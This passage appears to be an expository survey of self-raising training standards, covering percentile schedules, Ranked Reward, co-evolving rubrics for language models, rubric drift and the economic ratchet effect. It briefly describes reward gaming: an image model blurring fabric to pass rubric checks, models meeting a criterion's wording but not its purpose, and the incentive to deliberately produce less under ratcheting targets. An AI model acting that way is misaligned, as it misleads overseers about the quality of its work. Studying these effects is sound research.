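Such a check would need both scores and comparisons. If the weak and middle drafts each lost two points and raters still preferred the middle one, the standard would have risen uniformly, and the developer could correct the old scores or use only comparisons. If raters now preferred the weak one, the criteria would have changed, and the developer would have to decide which round's judgment to train on. Giving the same drafts to newly hired raters would show whether the original raters had changed through doing the work or people in general had come to expect more.

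## Percentile schedules and Ranked Reward: raising the pass mark by rule

Showing old outputs to raters again can reveal that a standard has moved, but only after the fact. A developer can avoid having to look for such shifts by moving the pass mark on purpose, with a formula that anyone can check. Behavioural psychologists developed such formulas in the 1970s for training animals and people, and reinforcement learning researchers published a very similar one in 2018.

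### Shaping and extinction

A rat that has never pressed a lever cannot earn a reward for pressing it. In the 1930s, B. F. Skinner addressed this problem with shaping, in which the trainer rewards the closest approximation the animal has managed so far, then requires a closer one. Bakken (2001), in *The Efficacy of Reinforcement Schedules and Knowledge of Results*, notes that earlier work on reward had dealt only with behaviour the animal already sometimes produced. In *Previous experience with delays affects delay discounting in animal model of ADHD*, thirsty rats got a drop of water first for being near a lever, then for touching it, and finally for pushing it. By the third day, all the rats pressed it reliably.

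Each step relies on extinction, which means withholding a reward that a behaviour used to earn. Standing near the lever brought water at first and later brought nothing. The animal's behaviour then tends to become more varied before it gives up, and one of the variations may be the touch that the trainer is waiting for. If the animal goes too long without a reward, it stops trying. Shaping therefore depends on withdrawing rewards for behaviour that used to earn them, which is what critics of rising standards object to, and its success depends on how quickly the trainer raises the standard.

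Trainers used to judge by eye when to raise the requirement, waiting until nearly every response passed. The reward rate dropped sharply after each increase and recovered as the learner caught up, so the learner was most likely to give up just after an increase.

### The percentile schedule

Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994), gives a primer on a method that replaces this judgment with a rule, so that different trainers would treat the same learner alike. In a percentile schedule, the trainer chooses *m*, the number of recent responses to remember, and *w*, the share of responses that should earn a reward. A new response earns one if it beats the *k*-th lowest of the last *m*, where

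k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

With m = 9 and w = 0.5, k is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Suppose a pupil's last nine stretches of work lasted 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12 minutes. The fifth lowest is 6, so a stretch of 7 minutes earns a reward. Some weeks later, the last nine are 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 18 minutes. The fifth lowest is now 12, so a stretch of 7 minutes no longer earns a reward.

The formula works because nine past values leave ten gaps where the next can fall: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. If the pupil is neither improving nor declining, and each stretch is independent of the last, the ten gaps are equally likely. Five of them lie above the fifth-lowest value, so half of all responses pass. While the pupil is improving, somewhat more than half pass. If the pupil gets worse, the pass rate falls until the old, better values drop out of the memory, and then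 the pass mark comes down.

A rule that rewards only a new personal best is a percentile schedule in which the learner must beat all of the last *m* responses. Setting k = m in the formula gives w = 1/(m + 1), so rewards become rarer as m grows. After 99 attempts, a steady learner has a 1% chance of setting a record on the next. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* (2020) criticizes teaching systems based on personal bests for this reason, and proposes percentile schedules for learners who need more frequent rewards.

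The evidence from people is thin. Athens and colleagues (2007) used percentile schedules to lengthen the time that four students spent on a task, and got the best results when m was 20, perhaps because a larger m makes the pass mark less sensitive to a few lucky or unlucky responses. *ABA Fundamentals*, a training company's website, reproduces the abstract of a study in which the time that children with developmental disabilities spent on task rose from 32% to 68%. The children also received feedback, and the researchers limited how the criterion could change, so the schedule may not account for all of the improvement.

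Bakken's own experiment found no significant effect. Sixteen students pressed a key as soon as they heard a beep. One group saw praise whenever they beat the median of their last 40 times, another only when a time was in their fastest 10%, and a control group saw nothing. The groups' mean reaction times were 215, 183 and 206 milliseconds, respectively. One very slow student distorted the first group's average. None of the groups got reliably faster with practice, so the students may have been near their limit from the start, leaving little for either schedule to improve.

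### Why a fixed pass mark stops teaching

With a fixed pass mark, an improving agent loses its training signal gradually. *Actor-Curator* (2026) gives a formula for how much is left when a fraction *p* of outputs pass. Under the group method described earlier, the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is

2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1.0 when half the outputs pass, 0.6 when 90% do, 0.2 when 99% do, and zero when all do. At 99%, about 92% of groups of eight outputs would contain only passes, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. The formula is symmetric, so a mark that only 10% of outputs reach gives as weak a signal as one that 90% reach. It therefore supports raising the mark as the agent improves, rather than simply setting a high one.

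In two-player games, an agent that plays against itself faces an opponent that improves exactly as fast as it does. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the resulting progression from easy to hard with cutting the training of Go programs from weeks or months (AlphaGo) to days (AlphaGo Zero). Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents at a four-player card game and then tested them against a fixed, rule-based opponent. An agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games, one trained against its older selves won 40.6%, and one trained against the fixed opponent won 37.8%. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison with the agent trained against the fixed opponent is also uneven, because that agent learned from only one seat at the table, while an agent playing itself learned from all four.

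### Ranked Reward step by step

Many practical problems have no opponent. In *Ranked Reward* (2018), Laterre, Cohen and colleagues wanted an agent to pack rectangles or boxes into the smallest possible bin, and made it compete with its own recent scores. Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. The agent packs 50 sets of items. Before each move it runs a tree search, trying out 300 continuations. A neural network guides the search by suggesting moves and estimating how the game will end.
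2. Each finished packing gets a raw score, the cost of an ideal bin divided by the cost of the actual one, where cost depends on the bin's dimensions. A perfect packing scores 1.0. The score goes into a buffer that holds the latest 250.
3. The algorithm finds a chosen percentile of the buffer, such as the 75th, and uses it as the threshold.
4. A packing above the threshold gets a reward of +1 and one below it gets −1. A packing exactly at the threshold gets +1 or −1 at random, unless it is perfect. Perfect packings always get +1.
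5. The network trains on examples drawn from the last 500 games.

With the 75th percentile, this is close to a percentile schedule with m = 250 and w = 0.25. Take four packings of the same items and let the threshold rise:

| Threshold | Score 0.90 | Score 0.93 | Score 0.96 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | −1 | random | +1 | +1 |
| 0.96 | −1 | −1 | random | +1 |
| 1.0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

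The random reward for ties stops the agent from settling for a score it can already reach. If a tie always earned +1, an agent that produced only packings scoring 0.96 could collect full rewards forever. Perfect packings need an exception because the threshold is 1.0 once more than a quarter of the buffer is perfect, and a perfect packing can only tie with it. Without the exception, the agent would then receive a random reward for a perfect packing.

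### What the bin-packing experiments found

Laterre and colleagues trained agents on problems with ten items. Three versions set the pass mark at the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile, and a fourth learned from raw scores. In training, all three ranked versions learned faster than the unranked one and reached higher scores, and the 75th percentile did best.

Their explanation starts from two-dimensional packing, where a perfect packing scores 1 and the next best scored 0.96. An agent learning from raw scores has to act on that difference of 0.04, which its network may not estimate accurately enough. Ranking widens the difference to 2, but the table shows that this benefit appears only once the threshold has risen past 0.96. At a threshold of 0.93 both packings get +1, so the ranked agent has less incentive than the unranked one to prefer the perfect packing.

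The percentile also matters. Laterre and colleagues suggest that at the 50th, too many mediocre packings earned +1, which slowed learning. At the 90th, few packings earned +1 early on, and more poor games remained. The formula from *Actor-Curator* would have favoured the 50th, where passes and failures balance, so learning evidently depends on which packings pass as well as on the amount of signal.

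They then tested the networks without tree search, including on larger problems than any in training. These are some of the mean scores:

| Training reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

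The 50th percentile now comes out best, or level with the best, in nearly every column. In three dimensions, every ranked version clearly beats the unranked one. In two dimensions, the easier setting, the unranked version beats the 75th percentile at all four problem sizes tested when neither uses search. So the 75th percentile produced the best agent for the training problems, but not the one whose skill carried over best.

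### Labels from older thresholds

Ranked Reward has a milder form of the problem that spoils pooled human ratings. At 50 games a cycle, the buffer covers five cycles but the training data cover ten. The oldest games in the training data keep rewards set by a threshold based on scores up to 750 games old. If the threshold has since risen from 0.92 to 0.94, a packing that scores 0.93 is labelled +1 in old games and −1 in recent ones.

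Laterre and colleagues did not test how much this harms training, but the design limits the damage in several ways. Only scores between the old and new thresholds get conflicting labels, and old games soon drop out of the training data, so the conflict can't accumulate as it did for the reward model trained on every round. Perfect packings never get conflicting labels. The rewards also affect the agent's choice of moves only indirectly, because the network learns to imitate the moves that the tree search preferred and uses the rewards to estimate how games will end. When the search reaches a finished packing, it can use a fresh reward instead of an outdated estimate.

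The algorithm also keeps the raw scores, so a developer could relabel all 500 games against the current threshold with almost no computation. This isn't possible when a human rater has given only yes-or-no answers.

### Hard problems mistaken for bad work

Laterre and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with comparing scores across different problems. A low score may mean that the agent packed badly or that the items were hard to pack. Suppose the best possible score is 1.0 on easy problems but 0.90 on hard ones, and the threshold is 0.94. A careless solution that scores 0.95 on an easy problem earns +1, while every solution to a hard problem earns −1, even the best possible one, so the agent learns nothing about solving hard problems. The problems in their experiments were all about equally difficult, and having the agent play the same one several times brought no improvement.

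One remedy is to keep a separate threshold for each problem. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an agent to decide how finely to encode each frame of a video. They kept a moving average of the agent's past results for every combination of video and target size. The agent earned +1 for beating that average and −1 for falling short, with the size limit taking priority over picture quality. On 3,062 test clips, it needed 6.28% less data than the standard method for the same quality. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the moving threshold, though a conventional way of handling the size limit had failed to give a reasonable solution.

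A separate threshold isn't always enough. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, compared an agent that learned from raw results with one that got +1 or −1 for beating or losing to an older version of itself on the same problem. The task was to schedule jobs on machines, and the figures show how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones:

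| Problem size | Raw results | Threshold from an older self |
|---|---|---|
| 15 jobs, 15 machines | 29.0% | 17.8% |
| 20 jobs, 20 machines | 27.5% | 191.9% |
| 30 jobs, 20 machines | 34.4% | 222.1% |

The threshold helped on the smallest problems and failed completely on the others. It came from the best version of the agent so far, which the researchers replaced only when a newer one did better, so the threshold could only rise. It also didn't keep the pass rate steady. An agent that can't yet beat its predecessor gets −1 almost every time, which may explain the failures. Pirnay and colleagues got good results at every size by letting the agent compare its position with its predecessor's throughout the game, which gives it far more to learn from than a single reward at the end.

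Ranked Reward can also stall when nobody knows the maximum score. Wang, Preuss and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a pencil-and-paper game in which the player draws as many lines as possible. Their agent reached 67 moves, one short of the best human score, while an older search program had reached 82. They warn that if the score list is too short, it fills with scores close to 67 and training gets stuck. Because the maximum is unknown, their version has no exception for perfect games. Once the threshold is 67, a coin flip decides the reward for another 67, and only a game better than any the agent has played is certain to be rewarded.

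### Self-relative thresholds in language-model training

Language-model developers now routinely measure an answer against the model's other answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is the group method that the formula from *Actor-Curator* describes. GRPO compares current answers to the same question, so it doesn't penalize an answer because the question is hard, and it doesn't use old thresholds.

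The comparison level rises, but the pass mark stays fixed because the criterion for a right answer doesn't change. When every attempt at a question is right, the signal vanishes. A variant called DAPO discards questions on which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. Another solution is to change the questions. *SPICE* (2025) has one role set questions for another to solve, and the setter's reward is 1.0 if the solver succeeds half the time, about 0.28 at a 90% success rate and 0.04 at 100%. The tasks get harder as the solver improves, without any change to what counts as success.

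*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) brings the percentile into language-model training by using a chosen quantile of a group's rewards, instead of their average, as the baseline. With the quantile at 0.4, the baseline is 0 if up to 60% of the answers are right and 1 if more are. When three of eight answers are right, those three get an advantage of about +2.1 and the wrong ones get zero. When seven are right, those seven get zero and the wrong one gets about −3.0. With a well-chosen quantile, roughly 80% of answers had an advantage of zero, yet accuracy on competition mathematics improved.

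This improvement is surprising, because a baseline subtracted from the score of every answer to a question should cancel out of the average update. Wu and colleagues prove that a higher baseline makes a model's answers more varied, but only for a simplified update in which the baseline does not cancel. The practical gain presumably comes from departures from the ideal case, such as small groups and caps on update size. In Wu and colleagues' training runs, most of the increase in randomness came from answers that scored below the baseline, much as an animal's behavior becomes more variable when its usual response is no longer rewarded.

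When a task has no right or wrong answers, the model can be rewarded for winning comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an AI judge compares the model's answers to the same request in pairs, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. However good the model becomes, its answers win half of their comparisons on average, so the reward can't saturate while the judge can still tell them apart. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, so its own standard does not drift during training. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) instead rewards a model for beating other models, and chooses opponents based on how well the model is doing. Switching to a stronger opponent raises the pass mark, so an answer that used to win may now lose.

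*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses earlier attempts to recompute the reward scale for each task at the start of every training segment, then holds it fixed until the next segment. Rewards within a segment are therefore comparable, and the developer knows exactly when the scale changed.

### A rule compared with a rater

A rater who grows stricter without being told to may produce much the same pattern of rewards as these rules. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes stayed near a fifth while the models improved, and a percentile rule set to fail the worst fifth would have given a similar result. But a developer can look up the rule's threshold on any date, whereas Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct the drift in visitors' standards from more than a million votes.

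The rule also doesn't change how quality is measured. After the threshold rises, the tighter of two packings of the same items is still the better one. A human rater who becomes stricter may also start to care about different things, and you can't tell from a yes or no whether they have. A person who understood a percentile rule could deliberately do worse to keep the pass mark low. In Ranked Reward a poor score also lowers the threshold for later games, but the algorithm trains the agent to win each game separately, so the agent isn't rewarded for making later games easier.

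All these advantages depend on having a measure of quality, and developers turn to human raters because they lack one. But a percentile schedule needs only a ranking, not a precise measure. A trainer teaching someone to drink through a straw can rank five steps, from holding the glass to sucking on the straw, and apply the formula to the ranks. A developer could likewise ask raters where a new output ranks among a set of recent ones, then use the formula to determine whether it passes. The raters' strictness would then not affect the reward, but a change in their criteria still would.

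## Rubrics rewritten as a language model improves

Some developers score a language model's answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and deliberately rewrite the rubric during training so that different answers keep getting different scores. An AI judge applies the rubric. In the first three systems described here, EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and RACE, the judge stays the same throughout training, so any change in the standard comes from the text of the rubric, which a developer can read.

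### How a rubric becomes a reward

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. Each criterion carries points, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is its total divided by the most it could have earned. For example, a rubric for a meeting notice might give 5 points for the right date, 3 for the right place and 2 for fitting on one page, and subtract 4 for promising refreshments that nobody has arranged. A one-page notice that has the right date and place but promises such refreshments scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.6.

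This score is the reward. Once the model has learned to write notices, four attempts may all give the date and place, fit on one page and invent nothing. The model learns nothing from them because they all score 1.0, just as it would if every output reached a fixed pass mark.

A new criterion gives 5 points for saying whom to contact, which two of the four notices do. Those two still score 1.0, while the others drop to 10/15, or 0.67, even though they are no worse than before. The first two now have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, which gives the model a training signal again.

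*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives a short derivation of why these gaps matter. The model's average score on a set of answers is the sum of each answer's score times its probability. Moving a small amount of probability ε from answer *j* to answer *i* changes that average by

ε × (score of *i* − score of *j*)

The incentive to prefer one answer to the other therefore comes entirely from the gap between their scores. If the rubric scores both the same, there is no incentive, however much they differ in quality.

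### EvoRubrics: a writer and a model trained together

Ding and colleagues train a rubric writer alongside the model that answers questions. Both are copies of one base model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. A full cycle for one medical question goes like this:

1. The model writes four answers. The writer, which sees only the question, writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria each.
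2. The judge scores every answer against every rubric, which makes 16 scores.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics.
4. Each rubric's reward has four equal parts: how widely it spreads the answers' scores, how varied its criteria are, how closely it resembles a rubric that experts wrote for the question, and how much the answers improve by the experts' standard when the model revises them with its help.
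5. The algorithm updates both the model and the writer, then moves on to new questions.

The models were trained on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with expert-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 harder ones. The test used the experts' rubrics, so the standard for measuring progress stayed fixed. The table shows the average share of available points earned by models of two sizes.

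| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 25.9% |
| Imitating example answers (the starting point for the rows below) | 23.8% | 34.3% |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8% | 38.3% |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0% | 37.7% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 42.3% |

OnlineRubrics also changes its standard during training. At every step, an outside language model compares pairs of answers and adds criteria to a pool. In Ding and colleagues' test, it did no better than fixed rubrics with the larger model and badly damaged the smaller one's performance. They ran each experiment only once and set up this rival method themselves, so the size of its failure may not be typical. Still, adding criteria as a model improves evidently doesn't guarantee better training.

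### DynamicRubric: criteria written after reading the answers

DynamicRubric's rubric writer sees the model's answers before writing the criteria, so it doesn't have to guess from the question alone which criteria will separate them. The model produces eight answers to a prompt, and the writer then lists yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen judge applies the whole list to every answer, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

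Training alternates between the writer and the model. While the model is frozen, the writer is rewarded for criteria that some of the eight answers meet and others don't. If a share *p* of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the reward, which is zero if all eight pass, 0.11 if seven do, and 0.25 if four do. The formula favours criteria that about half of the current answers meet, much as a percentile schedule can keep the pass rate near a half. It doesn't favour strictness itself, since a criterion met by one answer contributes as much as one met by seven.

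A criterion can split the answers for reasons unrelated to quality. It can even reward the worse half, because swapping every yes and no leaves *p*(1 − *p*) unchanged. The developers therefore also apply each new rubric to seven answers from an existing dataset, already ranked from best to worst, and reward the writer when the rubric reproduces that ranking. The writer doesn't see these answers while writing the rubric. The developers then freeze the writer and train the model on its scores, and the next round begins with answers from the improved model.

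DynamicRubric raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, from 38.5% to 67.1%. Training with fixed rubrics written by a model almost 30 times as large reached 58.5%, and the best conventional reward model in the comparison reached 50.6%. DynamicRubric also came first on the other three tests of open-ended writing. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search. Tencent reports significant gains in search volume and time spent but withholds the figures.

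*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* also tested the two parts of the rubric writer's reward. Across six sets of ranked answers, rubrics from the full version picked the better answer 58.1% of the time. That fell to 56.9% without the ranked examples and to 52.7% without the reward for splitting answers. The ranked examples added only about one percentage point, perhaps because a language model asked for criteria mostly writes sensible ones anyway.

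### RACE: rewriting where scores no longer differ

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often the training signal disappears because every answer to a prompt gets the same score. They used EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between 50 steps of training the model's answers and 50 steps of training its rubrics, and checked the same 100 prompts at intervals. The share of prompts with identical scores was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Over the second half of training, the model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. Updating the rubrics on a fixed schedule did not prevent answers from getting identical scores.

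Equal scores can mean that the rubric misses a real difference, or that the answers are practically the same. Only the first problem calls for a new rubric. RACE, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, tries to tell them apart. One model plays both roles, and a full cycle has four stages:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the model writes a rubric and eight answers, and a small frozen judge gives each answer an overall score based on the rubric.
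2. If the scores differ enough, the algorithm trains the model on them. If the answers are nearly identical in wording and meaning, it skips the group. If the answers differ but the scores don't, it also skips the group, but saves the best- and worst-scoring answers. (The printed formula picks the lowest score both times, presumably by mistake.)
3. When high, nearly equal scores have become common enough, the algorithm switches to training the rubrics. The model drafts eight rubrics for each saved prompt and earns more for those that widen the gap between the two saved answers in the original direction.
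4. When the rubrics stop improving, the algorithm goes back to training the answers.

As training went on, it switched to the rubrics sooner. The stretches spent on answers averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second.

The third stage can penalize a new rubric for correcting the old rubric's mistake. Suppose the old rubric scored the two saved answers 0.80 and 0.79. A new rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.60 gets the maximum reward of +1, while one that scores them 0.60 and 0.90 gets −1, even if the second answer is better. The old gap of 0.01 is little evidence that the first answer was better, and the algorithm saved the pair because the old rubric could not separate them.

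RACE still had the highest average in Chen and colleagues' comparison, scoring 73.0 across eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. EvoLM averaged 71.3 and the best fixed rubrics 71.1. Two other methods that update their rubrics or judges averaged 70.8 and 68.6. RACE limited the problem of equal scores but did not remove it, since the share of prompts with equal scores was 24.5% overall and did not rise towards the end.

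Skipping groups mattered as much as rewriting rubrics in the ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time. When the model trained on every group, the average fell to 70.8, slightly below the best fixed rubrics. When the algorithm skipped groups with equal scores but did nothing else in response to them, the average was 70.9. One likely reason is that the group method divides by the standard deviation. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last gets an advantage of about +2.6, even though the 0.01 difference may be an accident of the judge's arithmetic.

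### Old rubric writers against updated ones

These results combine several factors. A rubric can be tailored to the question or to the model's current answers, and the rubric writer can improve with training. Only some of these factors make the standard change as the model improves.

Ding and colleagues tested a rubric writer that they never updated. The smaller model did better with this frozen writer than with the experts' fixed rubrics, but worse than with the updated writer. The weakened versions of the system, including the one with the frozen writer, scored between 29.1% and 34.5%, compared with 27.8% for the expert rubrics and 36.6% for the full system. Updating the writer therefore added between 2 and 7.5 points, and the rest of the 9-point advantage over the expert rubrics did not depend on updating. They suggest that a model learns more easily from rubrics written by a copy of itself.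 Averaging over four rubrics, where the experts supplied one, may also have helped.

DynamicRubric's developers ran a more direct test. After one round, they trained the improved model further, using either the existing rubric writer or one updated on the improved model's answers. The updated writer produced larger gains on all four writing tests. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain this, because a writer given extra training on the original model's answers improved less and sometimes got worse. But the old writer also read the improved model's answers and wrote new criteria for them, so the rubric changed in both conditions. The test therefore shows the benefit of keeping the writer's training up to date, but it doesn't show whether a changing rubric is better than a fixed one.

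*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching for documents. A rubric model writes three criteria for each search or answer and scores the step against them. The baseline used the same three criteria for every step of every question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, writing criteria for each step raised the share of exactly correct answers from 38.0% to 42.8% with one language model and from 35.0% to 36.4% with another. But the fixed criteria were also generic, so the gain may have come from tailoring criteria to each step, whether or not they change as the agent improves.

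Tian and colleagues also reran the method used to train DR Tulu, an agent for long research tasks. The method keeps a set of rubrics and updates it based on the agent's current work. It did worse than fixed, question-specific rubrics in all six combinations of dataset and model, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The questions in their study have short factual answers, which may not suit a method designed for open-ended research.

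A cleaner test of the curriculum view would be to freeze the rubric writer at the end of training and use it to train a new model from the beginning. If the new model did just as well, the late rubrics were better and the gradual change added nothing. If it did worse because the late rubrics failed all of its early answers, the order of the rubrics mattered. None of these studies includes this experiment in its main results.

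### The same judge, different verdicts

A study of image generation reports that a rubric's standard can move even when nobody rewrites it to keep up with the model. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained a model for virtual try-on, which takes a photo of a person and a photo of a garment and produces an image of the person wearing it. For each pair of photos, a language model wrote a rubric and then checked the generated images against it. The share of rubric items that the images failed went down and then up:

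| Stage of training | Failed rubric items |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40, when the reward peaked | 3% |
| Step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the reward itself was changing, because the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. The simpler explanation is that the images had changed. In the researchers' own measure, another model counts visible errors and weights them by severity. The average score fell from 6.02 before training to 5.06 at step 40, then rose to 5.60 at step 60. They also observe that models trained on rubrics learned to blur the fabric, probably because a smooth garment passes more yes-or-no checks than a detailed one with a flaw in its pattern.

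The way the judge worked also counts against their reading. A human rater who has seen hundreds of good images may come to expect more, but this judge received only a pair of photos, a rubric and a generated image, with no record of earlier ones. The same image with the same rubric should have had the same chance of passing at step 60 as at step 5, unless the company that runs the judge had changed it between those steps. Ikezogwo and colleagues mention such changes as a risk but don't report one.

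One result in their error counts does support their claim. At step 60 the images had fewer errors than before training (5.60 against 6.02) but failed more rubric items (15% against 11%), which quality alone doesn't explain. However, the error counts come from a fixed set of test photos, while the failure rates come from whichever photos came up in training, each pair with its own rubric. In a parallel run with a different reward, each step covered only 24 images. A few difficult garments or demanding rubrics could produce a four-percentage-point difference.

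Having the judge rescore saved images with their original rubrics, like the archived outputs discussed earlier, would settle the matter.

### A drift measure that overlooks strictness

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a measure for checks of this kind. The developer keeps a fixed set of answers, has them scored on a criterion at the start of training and again later, and calculates

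drift = 1 − correlation(later scores, first scores)

Shan and Shao recommend a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the answers. They say nobody has yet validated the measure.

The drift measure works well for changed criteria. When the rater in the earlier example started giving accuracy more weight, the accurate draft and the readable one switched places in the ranking. With only those two drafts, the correlation is −1 and the drift is 2, the highest possible value.

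The drift measure doesn't capture a level shift. When the standard in the first example rose from 2 to 6, every draft lost four points, but the correlation is 1 and the drift is zero. Ratings of the re-rated voices from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge typically shifted by 0.77 points, but their drift would be only 0.04 if calculated with an ordinary correlation.

With yes-or-no criteria, however, the measure reacts strongly to a change in strictness. If a judge at first passes the best eight of ten saved answers and later passes only the best four, the correlation falls to 0.41 and the drift is 0.59, even though the judge still agrees with the original order. If all ten passed at the start, which is when a developer would want to rewrite the rubric, the correlation is undefined because the first scores don't vary. Reporting the change in the average score next to the correlation would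 address most of these problems.

Shan and Shao list three causes of drift: the model's answers change, so a criterion such as "factual accuracy" applies to different material; the model learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose; and the judge itself changes. A frozen judge that scores each answer in a fixed set separately will show no drift from the first two causes, apart from random variation. Measuring drift on a fixed set could therefore reveal whether the try-on judge had changed, but not whether the image model had learned to get undeserved high scores by blurring the fabric.

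### When new criteria contradict old ones

A new criterion does not contradict the old rubric if it only separates answers that used to tie, as the contact details did in the meeting notice. It can contradict the old rubric if the answers already had different scores. Suppose two notices both have the right date and place, but one runs to two pages and says whom to contact, while the other fits on one page and doesn't. The original rubric scores them 0.8 and 1.0. Adding a 5-point criterion for contact details changes the scores to 0.87 and 0.67, so training now favours the longer notice.

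Rubrics can also become more specific without changing their aim. Shan and Shao cite an example from EvoLM, whose mathematics rubrics at first required accuracy in general terms and later stated the expected answer, 144, and how to derive it. Answers are easier to check against the later rubrics, but if the rubric writer miscalculated, these rubrics penalize correct answers that the earlier ones would have accepted.

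Some contradictions occur within a single rubric. During training, the EvoRubrics writer produced such a rubric for a question about the warning signs of a dangerous throat swelling. The rubric subtracts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing noise, but also subtracts 5 for avoiding specific medical terms. It adds 9 points for explaining why immediate medical evaluation matters, but subtracts 6 for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. The writer apparently put minus signs on criteria that should have earned points. Averaging over four rubrics dilutes such mistakes. A person who read the rubric would notice them, but the training loop doesn't include human review.

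The main protection against drifting criteria is a fixed point of comparison. EvoRubrics uses the experts' rubrics, DynamicRubric uses ranked answers, and ARCO trains its rubric model so that the scores for an agent's steps add up to 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. RACE keeps the order of the saved pairs, which guards against reversals but may preserve old errors. All four also penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version, which limits how much it can forget.

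Ding and colleagues also removed the experts' rubrics from the writer's reward. The smaller model still scored 34.0% on HealthBench, close to the full system's 36.6%. On a second medical benchmark, however, its score fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%, while the full system raised it to 60.5%. On a test of following detailed instructions, it satisfied every constraint 34.5% of the time, down from 47.8% before training, while the full system improved to 53.9%. The comparison with experts seems to have protected skills that the training questions did not exercise. But training directly on the experts' fixed rubrics lowered both scores by about as much, so a changing standard is not the only possible cause of the loss.

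*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the criteria. Its agent searches legal sources to predict the charge and sentence in a criminal case, and its reward depends partly on whether the prediction is correct and partly on how its searches score against rubrics. The rubrics do not change during a training round. After the round, a language model compares searches that led to better and worse predictions in the same case and proposes new criteria. The system merges these with the existing criteria and keeps those that give the better searches higher scores on pairs set aside for testing. Yang and colleagues report that evolving rubrics outperformed fixed ones. A criterion that passes the check can still reverse a preference from an earlier round, but the developer can detect this by comparing the two versions of the rubric.

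## Production targets that follow output: when workers hold back

A factory manager who beats this year's production target may get a harder one next year, so a manager who expects this may produce less now. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) describes the same behaviour among workers paid by productivity, who produce less than they could because they anticipate "ratcheted-up" expectations. The robots and language models discussed so far had no incentive to hold back, because their training was only meant to raise the ratings of their current outputs.

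### Planners and factories

Weitzman (1980) writes in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that economic planners almost universally use current performance to set future targets. This was a particular problem in Soviet-type economies, where a central planner told firms how much to produce. A firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. The planner has to learn from past output, which gives the firm a reason to hide its capacity.

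Soviet researchers also worked on such planning problems. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces their work to 1969, when V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow began to model organisations whose subordinates pursue their own goals. By the 1980s, Soviet researchers were studying farsighted subordinates, and a Kazakh group had introduced planning rules meant to reward honesty at metal producers. At first, Soviet and Western researchers did not cite each other.

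### What an extra unit of output is worth

Weitzman modelled an enterprise that chooses its output over many periods under uncertainty, while its results feed into later targets. A simpler version without the uncertainty shows how much the incentive shrinks. Each year the firm earns

bonus = b × (output − target)

The planner then moves the target a share λ of the way from its old level to the firm's actual output. The firm discounts future income at rate r, so a bonus of 1 next year is worth 1/(1 + r) today.

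Take b = 1, λ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, and suppose the firm makes one extra unit this year before returning to its usual output. It gains 1 now and loses part of its bonus in every later year:

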